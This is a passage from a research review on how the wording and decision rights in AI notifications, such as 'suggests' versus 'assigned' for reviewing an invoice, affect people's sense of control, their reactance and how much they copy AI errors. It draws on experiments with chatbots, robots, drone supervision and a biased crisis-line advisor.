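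Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) noted in *Intentional Binding* that many experiments compare people who act with people who only watch or listen, and that bodily movement can itself distort the perception of time. They first reproduced the usual binding effect with such a comparison. Then they had participants press a key in both conditions. In one, a shape changed colour only after the press. In the other, the shape had already been changing colour and did so again after the press, so it seemed that it would have changed anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but their time estimates showed no difference in binding between the two.

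This result also counts against the causal explanation, because participants presumably didn't think they had caused a change that was going to happen regardless. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest a more basic explanation, that people perceive any events that seem to belong together as closer in time. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were about equally predictable. Voluntary movements produced no more binding than passive ones, though both produced more than external events.

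However, *The Power of Suggestion* describes an experiment in which binding fell when a posthypnotic suggestion made people experience their own actions as involuntary. The second experiment by Caspar and colleagues is also hard to explain by movement or causation alone, since agents pressed a key and caused a tone whether or not they had to follow the instruction. Perhaps binding depends mostly on causation, and intention adds a little. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, the effect of intention was rather small in the studies that found one.

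Attention, rather than control, could explain some of the free-choice results. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a theory that people judge time by counting internal pulses and miss some when they are busy with something else. Choosing among several keys might keep people busier than pressing an assigned one, which would shorten their estimates. Barlas and Obhi reply that participants also chose among keys when they timed a key press on its own, so subtracting those judgements should remove the effect of choosing. This reply doesn't apply to experiments that ask people to estimate the gap directly, including those by Caspar and colleagues, because they have no such baseline to subtract.

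Ratings therefore deserve more weight than binding when judging interface wording. They have their own bias, but they don't depend on an unsettled theory of time perception, and people consistently report less control or responsibility when they act on instructions they can't refuse. A study that found a small effect of wording on binding and none on ratings would be hard to interpret.

### From key presses to notifications

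Most of these experiments compare free choice with instruction, but neither version of the notification about invoice 4417 offers a free choice, such as letting the employee pick any invoice from a list of those waiting. The assistant has already picked the invoice, whether the notification reads "The payables assistant suggests that you review invoice 4417" or uses "has assigned" instead. If the employee acts on the suggestion without considering the other invoices, her position is rather like that of a participant who has only one key to press.

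Replacing "assigned" with "suggests" is a much smaller change than the one Barlas and Kopp tested, so its effect is probably smaller too. Letting participants choose among four keys, instead of telling them which to press, raised their control ratings by only about half a point on a six-point scale. The experiment more closely resembles an AI decision aid that restricts people's options than it does a change of verb.

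The verb could have a larger effect if it changes whether the employee believes she has the final say. In the second experiment by Caspar and colleagues, believing they could refuse raised agents' ratings of their own responsibility from 37% to 83%. But the experimenters had explained the rules in advance. The word "suggests" is a much weaker sign that refusal is allowed, particularly for an employee who knows from experience that ignoring suggestions has consequences.

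Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2020), in *Time for Action*, came closer to isolating the effect of words. In their first study, 50 students held down a mouse button to inflate an on-screen balloon until it popped. While they pressed, a recorded voice said either "Press" or "Stop". Damen and colleagues had told them that the voice was irrelevant to the task, so it had no authority and following it brought no reward. Participants still judged the interval to be longer after "Press" (3.06 seconds) than after "Stop" (3.01 seconds). When another 50 students watched the computer inflate the balloon, the words made no reliable difference.

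Damen and colleagues propose that people feel in control when they seem to be the only likely cause of their actions, and that a voice telling them what to do suggests another cause. They also describe their 2014 experiment, in which a computer displayed the word "left" or "right" before participants acted. When participants could see the word, they reported less control if their action matched it than if it didn't. If this applies to notifications, following one that says "suggests" or "assigned" could weaken the employee's sense of control, because in both cases the AI named the action first.

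The balloon experiments can't show which wording would weaken the feeling of control more, because "Press" and "Stop" are equally strong commands to do different things. In a third study, Damen and colleagues added an unrelated word, "Swim", to test whether "Press" weakens the feeling of control or "Stop" strengthens it. "Press" again produced the longest estimates, which fits the idea that matching instructions weaken the feeling of control. The effect of "Stop" is unclear, because the paper's text reports shorter estimates for "Stop" than for "Swim", while the averages for the separate time intervals show the reverse.

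A further obstacle is that reviewing an invoice takes minutes and involves many decisions that the notification leaves open, such as whether to check the purchase order, query the amount or change the account. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which taking away control over a joystick reduced binding when people missed their target, but not in the same way when they hit it. An employee who finds and corrects a wrong account number in invoice 4417 might likewise feel in control of the review, even though the AI assigned it to her.

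## When does commanding wording provoke resistance?

An instruction can weaken people's feeling of control, and it can also lead some people to refuse, do the opposite, or turn against whoever gave it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people react this way to restore a freedom that the instruction has threatened, a motivation he called reactance. Much of the evidence on commanding wording comes from research on reactance, though these studies deal more often with health advice than with work.

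### From a threatened freedom to a refusal

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes the process in four steps. First, a person believes she is free to do something, which means she knows about the option and feels able to take it. A message or event then threatens or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, which researchers now usually measure as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Finally, she tries to restore the freedom.

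The effect of "must" depends partly on whether the employee already believed the choice was hers. Suppose she has always chosen which invoice to review next, and one morning a notification reads, "You must review invoice 4417 now." She gets annoyed and starts thinking of reasons why the assistant has its priorities wrong. She might then leave invoice 4417 until last. If she can't, she might restore her freedom indirectly by encouraging a colleague to ignore the assistant, or retaliate against the source of the threat by telling everyone how bad the assistant is. But if her manager has always set the order of her work, the notification doesn't take away any freedom she thought she had, and the theory gives no reason to expect resistance.

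Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers looked for its results, such as people doing what a message had told them not to do. Over the past 20 years, researchers have developed questionnaires to measure it. In *Polite But Boring?*, the chatbot experiment mentioned earlier, participants rated the threat with statements such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to pressure me". They also rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. Other studies also measure negative thoughts, by having coders rate what people write or having people rate their own thoughts. Researchers then look at whether people agree with the message, intend to follow it or actually follow it.

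These scales don't measure whether people thought they had the freedom in the first place. This gap matters more in a job where someone else assigns the tasks than in a campaign against drinking, because adults know they can drink.

People can also stop resisting an instruction without accepting it. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that people who try and fail to regain a freedom may give up and feel that they have lost control. People tend to be more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible. An employee who could decline a review but would have to justify her refusal might therefore protest more than one who could never decline. A manager who hears no complaints from the second employee shouldn't conclude that she is happy with the wording.

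Reactance theory holds that a perceived threat leads to reactance, but people might instead get angry first and then describe the message as threatening. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested the theory's order against the logical alternatives in a web experiment with 955 people. The theory's order was clearly better supported.

The participants were giving advice, not receiving it. When the request was vague, they felt more threatened if they thought the person asking could have controlled the problem. They then showed more reactance and gave worse advice. An employee who has to check drafts that the assistant should have got right might react similarly, still doing the review but with less care. An experimenter who recorded only whether she did it would miss the change.

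### How strong is the effect?

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and its findings generally fit the theory. According to a news report on the analysis, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), people felt more threatened when messages used forceful language. Feeling more threatened was linked to more anger and negative thoughts, which were in turn linked to being less persuaded. This last link was consistent but relatively weak.

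A separate meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), gives figures for similar links. It covers 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, probably including some of the same ones.

| Link | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| More threatening language and anger | 0.21 |
| More threatening language and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
| More threatening language and reactance overall | 0.20 |
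| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.20 is modest. If half of a group read a forceful message and the other half read a mild one, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful message would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

The effect on what people decide is probably smaller still. If forceful language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, the effect would be roughly the product of the two correlations, 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. Even that estimate assumes anger causes all of the drop in persuasion, but people who already dislike a piece of advice may take offence at its wording more easily. For comparison, O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to tell a story,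 and found a typical difference in persuasiveness of about 0.10, which they thought too small to matter much.

Responses vary a lot around these averages. Ma and colleagues found that results differed widely between studies, partly depending on participants' age and gender. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who were generally prone to reactance. A wording that barely changes an office's average response could still infuriate a few people there.

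The experiments also rarely change only a verb. The forceful messages that Ma and colleagues analysed contained words such as "must" and "have to", but also sweeping claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader had no choice. The mild messages often used suggestion wording, such as "could" or "consider". Many experiments combined several forceful features, so it is hard to tell which ones people reacted to. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, the mild anti-drug advertisement read "It's your health, your body, your brain" and the controlling one read "Only complete idiots would do drugs". Readers may have objected to the insult more than to any loss of freedom.

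Petrova reports that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Perhaps one "must" is enough to make a message sound like an order, and the exclamation marks add little. "Assigned to you" is different because it contains none of the forceful features listed above, and people might read it as routine.

### Commands from chatbots and robots

Of the reactance experiments described here, the one in *Polite But Boring?* comes closest to testing an AI notification. Its 158 participants, all in the United States, imagined that they had decided to follow a recommendation, such as eating better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but now intended to do the opposite. Each discussed two such situations with a chatbot, one that mainly concerned themselves (diet, sleep or money) and one that concerned society (travel, water use or voting). After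 a participant typed what they intended to do, the language model GPT-4o replied with one or two sentences to correct them, in one of three styles.

The direct chatbot told participants what not to do and what to do instead, as in "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead." One polite reply began "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal" and gave examples. In the third style, verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to let a blunter opinion slip before correcting itself. A participant who planned to use a hosepipe read "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider", followed by a gentler alternative.

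The table shows average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), except for the last two rows, which classify participants' written answers about what they would do next.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Got attention and made people think | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
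| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Reply had no effect on intention | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would do as the chatbot advised | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot caused less anger than the other two, seemed less threatening and was more persuasive. Three times as many of its replies as of the direct chatbot's led people to say they would change their plans. Verbal leakage, which opened bluntly and ended with a suggestion, was about as threatening as direct wording, so a soft ending doesn't seem to cancel out a blunt opening.

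Even so, the direct chatbot's average threat rating was well below the middle of the scale. On average, participants who used it disagreed that it had threatened their freedom, though less firmly than those who used the polite one. This fits the modest effects in the meta-analyses.

Participants' comments link these ratings to control and reliance. One person wrote that the polite chatbot's tone made them "feel like I was in charge of my final decision". Another, who had the direct chatbot, wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is an example of under-reliance that did not come from doubt about the advice.

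The evidence on intentions is weaker than the evidence from the ratings. The written answers concern imaginary decisions, and only one researcher classified them, without knowing which style each person had seen. The statistical test also treats the 316 answers as independent, although each person gave two. That probably doesn't explain the result, since the difference between styles would still be statistically significant, though only barely, if everyone's second answer added no information.

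A larger problem is that the styles differed in more than how forceful they were. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the polite one could add, for instance, that a meal would be healthier. By saying "I respect your choice," the polite chatbot also told people that the decision was theirs. A designer who only changed "You should" to "You might" shouldn't expect the same improvement.

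In the scenario, the chatbot's advice also matched what participants had already decided was right, so the experiment can't show whether polite wording would make people more willing to accept bad advice, such as a wrong draft entry.

Several experiments have also used robots to give commands. Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language*, tested an artificial adviser that used either mildly or strongly controlling language to try to change people's choices in a game. The adviser was plain text, a robot with elementary social cues or a robot with advanced social cues. People perceived it as more human-like when its language was less controlling. They picked the robot with advanced social cues as the most expert adviser, but trusted the plain text most.

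Researchers disagree about whether giving a machine a face reduces resistance to its commands. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots* (2018) reports more reactance to a robot with more social cues, such as head movements and an expressive voice, particularly when people felt involved in the task. According to *Polite But Boring?*, Roubroeks and others also found in 2011 that advice on sustainability aroused more reactance when the adviser seemed more like a social being. But the same paper cites a study of dietary advice by Ghazali and others, in which commands provoked more reactance when they came as text than when they came from a robot. A company that gives its payables assistant a cartoon face therefore can't assume that employees will object less to its orders.

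### Telling people they are free to refuse

A request can be direct and still acknowledge that the other person may refuse. In the "but you are free" technique, someone makes a request, such as asking a stranger for bus fare, and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." According to reactance theory, the added words restore the freedom that the request threatened.

The technique became well known after a 2013 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter, which covered 42 studies and about 22,000 people. Adding the words roughly doubled people's chance of agreeing, according to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a blog post about the research. VICE's *Get What You Want from People* suggested that readers might hardly need any other technique.

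Later work gives reason for doubt. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with a total of 19,528 participants. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, and it was stronger when people met face to face. But Fillon and colleagues rated only seven studies as having a low risk of bias, and the average effect in those was 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.40).

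Suppose 20 out of 100 people would agree to the plain request. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.44 would raise that to about 36. An effect of 0.11 would raise it to only 23, with a confidence interval from about 15 to 34. The better studies are therefore compatible with a large increase in agreement, no change, or some decrease. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that only 6% of experiments like these would find a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce 5%. The doubling that made the technique famous may owe a lot to weak studies and to the publication of mainly successful ones.

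Reminders of freedom, if they work, probably suit assignments better than suggestions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that they can have no effect, or even backfire, when the message is already mild or the reminder is too short. "Invoice 4417 is assigned to you, but you can return it to the queue without giving a reason" corrects a real misunderstanding. "You might like to review invoice 4417, but of course the choice is yours" repeats what the employee already understood, and she may wonder why the assistant is reassuring her.

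Wording can also leave people some freedom without inviting them to refuse, by offering a choice of how to comply. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which messages about preventing cancer provoked less reactance when they offered two ways to comply, sunscreen or protective clothing, than when they offered one. Similarly, an interface that assigns a compulsory review might let people choose whether to do it before lunch or before the end of the day.

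Gentler wording can therefore be at least as influential as commanding wording. The polite chatbot changed more minds than the blunt one, and people who are told they may refuse a request are, if anything, more likely to grant it. If a company switches from "assigned" to "suggests" so that employees will think for themselves, they might instead accept more of the assistant's drafts because they no longer feel like resisting.

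### When people accept or prefer commands

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that controlling language can make a message clearer and quicker to grasp. If a payment to a fraudster will leave the bank in five minutes, "Stop payment 4417" is a better notification than "You may want to consider whether payment 4417 should go ahead." The employee presumably wants to stop the payment too, so the command hardly restricts what she would choose to do. None of the scenarios in *Polite But Boring?* was this urgent, so it provides little evidence about alarms.

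*Polite But Boring?* cites work by Babel and others in which people who expected an assertive agent resisted commands less. It recommends letting users choose between a "coach-like" and an "assistant-like" style. It also cites a study in which a robot encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite version friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite version made them feel more competitive and work harder.

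Authority can provoke resistance or increase trust. Rosenberg and colleagues write that people are more likely to see a source as threatening if it has power over them or is an expert. Yet *Polite But Boring?* cites a study in which people trusted chatbots more when they communicated with more authority. This may be because authority reduces resistance only in matters where people accept it. The direct chatbot was less persuasive about social issues than about personal ones (2.39 compared with 2.84), and one participant objected that it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". The employee may likewise let the payables assistant decide which invoice comes next but resent it for telling her when to take her break.

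People who feel unsure may also mind commands less. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. In people who felt uncertain, it aroused no more reactance than a supportive message did. If this carries over to work, a new employee might accept "You must check the purchase order" as useful guidance, while someone with 20 years' experience might resent it. But the new employee is also less likely to know when the instruction is wrong, so her lack of resistance carries a risk.

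Polite wording may hold people's attention less well, though the evidence for this is thin. In written comments, some participants called the polite chatbot bland, monotone or scripted, and a few wished it had been firmer. One wrote, "The response was mild and I would probably just forget about it." But the three styles did not differ significantly on the scale measuring whether the message grabbed participants' attention and made them stop and think. The polite chatbot was less surprising, but that matters little for software in an accounts department.

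Each participant also saw only two replies, whereas the employee might receive 40 notifications a day. With that many, employees could stop noticing polite wording, and commands could become either more or less irritating. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which one threat to people's freedom makes them more sensitive to the next, and a "decoy" effect, in which people vent their annoyance at the first message and resist the second less. No one seems to have tested which of these happens with a queue of work notifications. In the meantime, a department that saves "must" for payments about to go wrong will give its employees fewer orders to resent and make the urgent ones easier to spot.

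## How much does the real right to decide matter, compared with the words?

The chatbot in *Polite But Boring?* could not force anyone to act, so participants were equally free to ignore it whichever style they read. At work, a company can change how free people are to ignore a notification without changing its wording. Researchers have varied who decides in several experiments, mostly with people who share work with a robot or supervise an AI system.

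### Who decides how to share the work

The closest match to "assigns" and "suggests" comes from manufacturing. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people make goods with a robot in a laboratory. In one condition, a support system divided the tasks between the person and the robot. In another, it proposed an allocation that the participant could revise. In the third, the participant decided. For the payables assistant, these would roughly correspond to an invoice the employee has to review, an invoice she can swap for another, and a list she picks from.

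Participants had more autonomy and control over the process when they allocated the tasks themselves, and they also put in more mental effort. They seemed less satisfied with the process when they had no influence.

A revisable proposal therefore seems closer to a free choice on some measures and closer to an assignment on others. Satisfaction differed mainly between people with no influence and people with some, so on that measure the proposal resembled free choice. It was closer to assignment on autonomy, process control and mental effort, where deciding for oneself stood out. If that is right, being able to revise a plan may stop people from resenting it without making them feel that it is theirs.

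Perhaps this is because a proposal saves people most of the planning. Someone who changes one item in a finished plan has thought less about the plan than someone who started from scratch. This explanation would also fit Damen and colleagues' earlier finding that people felt less in control when their action matched a word the computer had already shown them.

When the system took part in the allocation, participants' satisfaction also depended on how much they trusted it. An employee who thinks the payables assistant has poor judgement may therefore dislike its proposals even if she is free to change them.

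Tausch's dissertation, *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), covers this experiment and an earlier one, and describes the effects on satisfaction, autonomy, mental effort and process control as medium to large. In the earlier experiment, which took place online, 151 participants were asked to imagine making lollipops alongside a robot, a job with eight steps. Depending on the group, the robot, the management or the participant decided who would do each step. The robot's plan and the management's plan were the same, with four steps for the person and four for the robot.

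The average autonomy rating was 2.93 when participants allocated the steps, compared with about 1.59 when the robot did and 1.46 when the management did. Participants who allocated the steps were also more satisfied with how the decision was made, the resulting division of work and the day's output, although every group had supposedly made the same 10,000 lollipops. It made no detectable difference whether the robot or the management decided. Similarly, it made little difference in Barlas's experiment whether instructions came from a human or a robot.

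However, participants who allocated the steps could also give themselves less work. On average they took about three and a half steps instead of four, and six of the 50 kept only the one step that the robot couldn't do. Part of their greater satisfaction may have come from getting the tasks they wanted rather than from choosing them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking everyone which steps they would like and then assigning those steps to half of them.

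EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* describes 25 workers who learned to use a collaborative robot in their own workplace. They worked through two scenarios and reported more control and competence in the one that let them allocate the tasks. They also liked having the authority to decide. The group is small, and people who have just learned to use a new machine may enjoy being in charge of it more than they would after a year.

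### When the AI permits only one action

An AI can also limit people's decisions by taking options away. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people each supervised ten simulated drone flights online. Towards the end of each flight, the drone had a problem such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, the AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

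Participants who could select only one action made more correct decisions than any other group, and made them faster. But they felt less autonomous than every other group and found the work less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. Going from two actions to four or six made no clear difference to autonomy or meaningfulness, so the important step was from one action to two.

Participants rated their autonomy and how meaningful the work was several times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages implied by Faas and colleagues' statistical model. It leaves out the tenth flight, in which every action led to a crash.

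| Selectable actions | Autonomy after flight 1 | After flight 5 | After flight 9 | Meaningfulness after flight 1 | After flight 5 | After flight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.32 | 5.18 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.15 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.36 | 5.43 |

After one flight, the groups were fairly close together. By the fifth, the gap in autonomy had widened, mostly because people with a choice felt freer than before. That gap was no wider after the ninth flight than after the fifth, although Faas and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time. The gap in meaningfulness did keep growing, at least compared with the groups that had four or six actions.

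With only one action left, a participant could fail only by not pressing the button in time. The AI had supplied all the judgement, which made the drone safer but also made the work less meaningful, because the participant contributed only a click.

The improvement in results depends on the AI being right. If it had greyed out the correct action in two flights, participants with one selectable action would have lost both drones, however closely they were watching. In the invented invoice example, the AI gets 80 of 100 drafts right, so removing the "reject" button would produce 80 right decisions. The employee also made 80 right decisions at first, but 88 when she caught more errors. Whether a company gains or loses by removing the button therefore depends on how well its employees check the drafts, which it would have to measure.

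Restricting people's choices did not reduce their motivation, at least as measured by whether they had fun doing the task. Faas and colleagues expect such effects to appear over longer periods, because research on ordinary jobs links meaningful work to motivation and satisfaction. Participants spent only about ten minutes working with the system, so the experiment can't show whether someone would lose interest after six months of approving the only available option.

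Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions, by about 5 percentage points for each extra point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues take this as evidence that autonomy can improve performance, but performing well could easily have made participants feel more autonomous instead. Participants learned after every flight whether they had saved the drone. One of the two autonomy questions asked whether they could independently decide how to prevent crashes, and people who had just prevented several had good reason to say yes.

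More freedom can also lead to worse decisions. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment by De Vreede and others in which some people always had an AI's support and others chose each time whether to see it. Those who could choose felt more autonomous but performed worse. Faas and colleagues suspect this was because people with the choice used the support less, and it was mostly accurate.

Faas and colleagues consider it realistic that a person could only approve what an AI recommends, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. The job may seem pointless, but a company could use it to meet such a requirement on paper. Since two actions did about as much for autonomy as six, the company could also add a second option of little practical importance to make the person feel freer. Faas and colleagues warn that this may be unethical.

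The drone experiment shows only the combined effect of restricting people and advising them, because the AI greyed out exactly the actions it did not recommend. Adding a group that saw five actions marked "not recommended" but could still select them would have helped separate the two. If that group had felt as constrained as the group with one selectable action, the advice would have been enough to produce the effect, whereas if it had felt as free as the group with six, the lost options would have been responsible.

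### What people say they want

When people consider advice in the abstract, they say they want to keep the right to decide. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about four designs for health and financial advice. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They favoured information without a recommendation from an AI ("complete agency") and information with a recommendation from a human expert ("guided agency").

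By that standard, even "The payables assistant suggests that you review invoice 4417" goes too far. An AI that offered complete agency would list the waiting invoices with their amounts and due dates and let the employee choose. A human colleague who knew the suppliers could add, "I'd start with 4417." But people have a stronger claim to decide about their own health and savings than about the order in which they check their employer's invoices. An employee may expect her employer to set priorities and find a bare list unhelpful.

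The difference between AI and human advisers may also depend on how human the AI seems. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on research into following advice. People were more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but giving the AI human qualities nearly eliminated the difference. Wiesenfeld and Nov also acknowledge that many people keep using AI agents that make decisions for them, even though participants said they strongly preferred autonomy.

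People's preferences after using an AI are probably more informative than their answers to hypothetical questions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) asked participants in a negotiation game whether they would want an AI adviser, an AI coach, an AI delegate or no AI if they played again. They strongly preferred the adviser, even though the delegate, which gave them less control, had produced the best overall outcomes. Similarly, in the drone experiment, the arrangement that saved the most drones also made people feel least autonomous.

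However, participants had no comparable preference for the coach, although it too left them more control than the delegate did, so control can't be the whole explanation. People who chose the adviser often said it had worked well, and many mentioned trust, control or ease of use. Participants also wanted very different things. One wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own," while another preferred "that someone else make the decision".

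*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments on financial and romantic decisions. It describes using algorithms to make decisions as giving up control in exchange for better outcomes, and notes that researchers now dispute the earlier view that people hesitate by default to let machines decide. If people will make this exchange when the benefit is large enough, some employees might be happy to let the assistant order their queue, provided it does so better than they would.

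### When a system controls the work

People who lose the right to decide at work may find another way to influence the result. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. The officers started manipulating that information to affect the decision.

This is arguably worse for a bank than letting officers overrule the system openly, because the system then works from false information and the records don't show that an officer disagreed. An employee who isn't allowed to reject a draft entry could do something similar, such as changing the invoice date so that the assistant sends the invoice to someone else. A "reject" button would at least put her disagreement on record. Faas and colleagues also cite research on Uber drivers and other platform workers, which found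 that being managed by AI tools can weaken people's sense of control over how they work.

Whoever assigns the work can take people's wishes into account without letting them decide. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 200 people acted as managers and assigned a series of projects to either an AI or a human worker. For each project, they saw how accurate the AI and the worker were likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with an alternative task.

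Participants considered both accuracy and enjoyment. Collins and colleagues compared the weights of the two factors using a logistic regression, which models how each factor changes the odds of choosing the human. On average, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was 90% accurate and the worker 80%, the worker would need about 35 more points of enjoyment to offset the difference. Enjoyment counted somewhat more when the worker would dislike the project than when they would like it, so participants cared more about sparing people unpleasant work than about giving them pleasant work.

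In a second experiment, another 600 people made the same kind of decision but also saw whether the stakes were low, medium or high. Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 language models.

People needed 2.96 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. The language models also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, but most changed much more than people did. At low stakes, 17 of 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, while at high stakes 19 gave it less. In five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy at high stakes.

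If a language model assigned the invoices, it might therefore give weight to an employee's preferences when assigning routine bills but ignore them when assigning a large payment. A human manager would probably be more consistent. These were simple decisions with made-up numbers, though, and real managers would also have to consider who needs practice, who is overloaded and who will complain.

The workers in these experiments had no say, because their enjoyment was only a number that the manager could consider. This matters for interpreting the lollipop experiment, where people may have been more satisfied because they got tasks they liked or because they chose the tasks themselves. If the reason was getting tasks they liked, a considerate manager or AI system could achieve much the same by assigning those tasks. But if choosing also mattered, even a perfect assignment would be less satisfying.

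### The missing experiment on the verb

No published experiment appears to have changed only the verb, from "assigns" to "suggests" or "proposes", while keeping people's right to refuse the same. Most studies that come close to the question change both the wording and the right to refuse, comparing a choice worded as a choice with a duty worded as a duty.

The second experiment by Caspar and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed only whether people had the right to ignore it. The chatbot experiment in *Polite But Boring?* kept people's freedom the same but varied more than the force of the wording. Tausch and colleagues changed who had the power to decide, so their results can't show what would happen if a system merely called its decision a proposal.

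A rough comparison suggests that the right to decide matters more than the words. In the lollipop experiment, who allocated the steps accounted for 18% of the variation in satisfaction with the process. The average correlation of 0.20 between threatening language and reactance, mentioned earlier, corresponds to only 4% of the variation in reactance. These figures concern different outcomes, and the lollipop experiment compared full control with none, so we can't conclude that the right to decide matters four or five times as much. But changing only the verb would probably have a smaller effect than the forceful messages in the reactance studies, which often differed from the mild ones in other ways too.

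If the verb matters mainly to people who don't know whether they can refuse, a one-afternoon experiment could find a clear effect of wording that fades within a few weeks, as employees learn from experience whether they can hand invoices back. The same experiment could also miss an effect that appears only later, if people who keep reading "assigned" never try to return an invoice and so never learn that they can.

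## Do people copy fewer AI errors when the output describes instead of prescribing?

"Suggests" and "assigned" differ in how strongly they direct the employee, but both introduce prescriptive output in the notification about invoice 4417, because either way the assistant names something for the employee to do. Descriptive output would only report a fact, such as "The bank details on invoice 4417 don't match this supplier's last invoice," and leave the employee to decide whether to pay, phone the supplier or ask a colleague. Researchers have tested the difference between descriptive and prescriptive output more directly than the choice of verb, including in an experiment where an AI model gave the same bad advice in both forms.

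### Biased advice on a crisis line

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to handle calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries about men having mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake could do harm, since a violent patient could hurt a paramedic and the police could put a non-violent patient at risk.

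The summaries described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and some also mentioned that he was Muslim. Adam and colleagues assigned these details at random, so the same emergency involved a white man for some participants and a Black man for others.

One group decided without AI. Everyone else received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, a language model. The unbiased version was equally likely to recommend the police whatever the man's race or religion, while the biased version was much more likely to do so if he was Black or Muslim. Adam and colleagues trained this bias into it with only 2,000 short example sentences.

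Some participants saw the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help. Everyone was equally free to ignore the AI, so participants had the same final say whichever form of output they saw.

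The table shows how the man's race and religion affected the odds that a participant called the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio above 1 means more calls to the police about Black or Muslim men. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | Clinicians: African-American man | Clinicians: Muslim man | Non-experts: African-American man | Non-experts: Muslim man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
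| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased model, recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Unbiased model, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased model, recommendation | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Participants showed no significant bias on their own, but they did when given the biased model's recommendations. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police about 30% of white men would do so for about 40% of Black men in the same situations. Clinical experience gave no obvious protection. But the biased model's flags produced no significant bias in either group.

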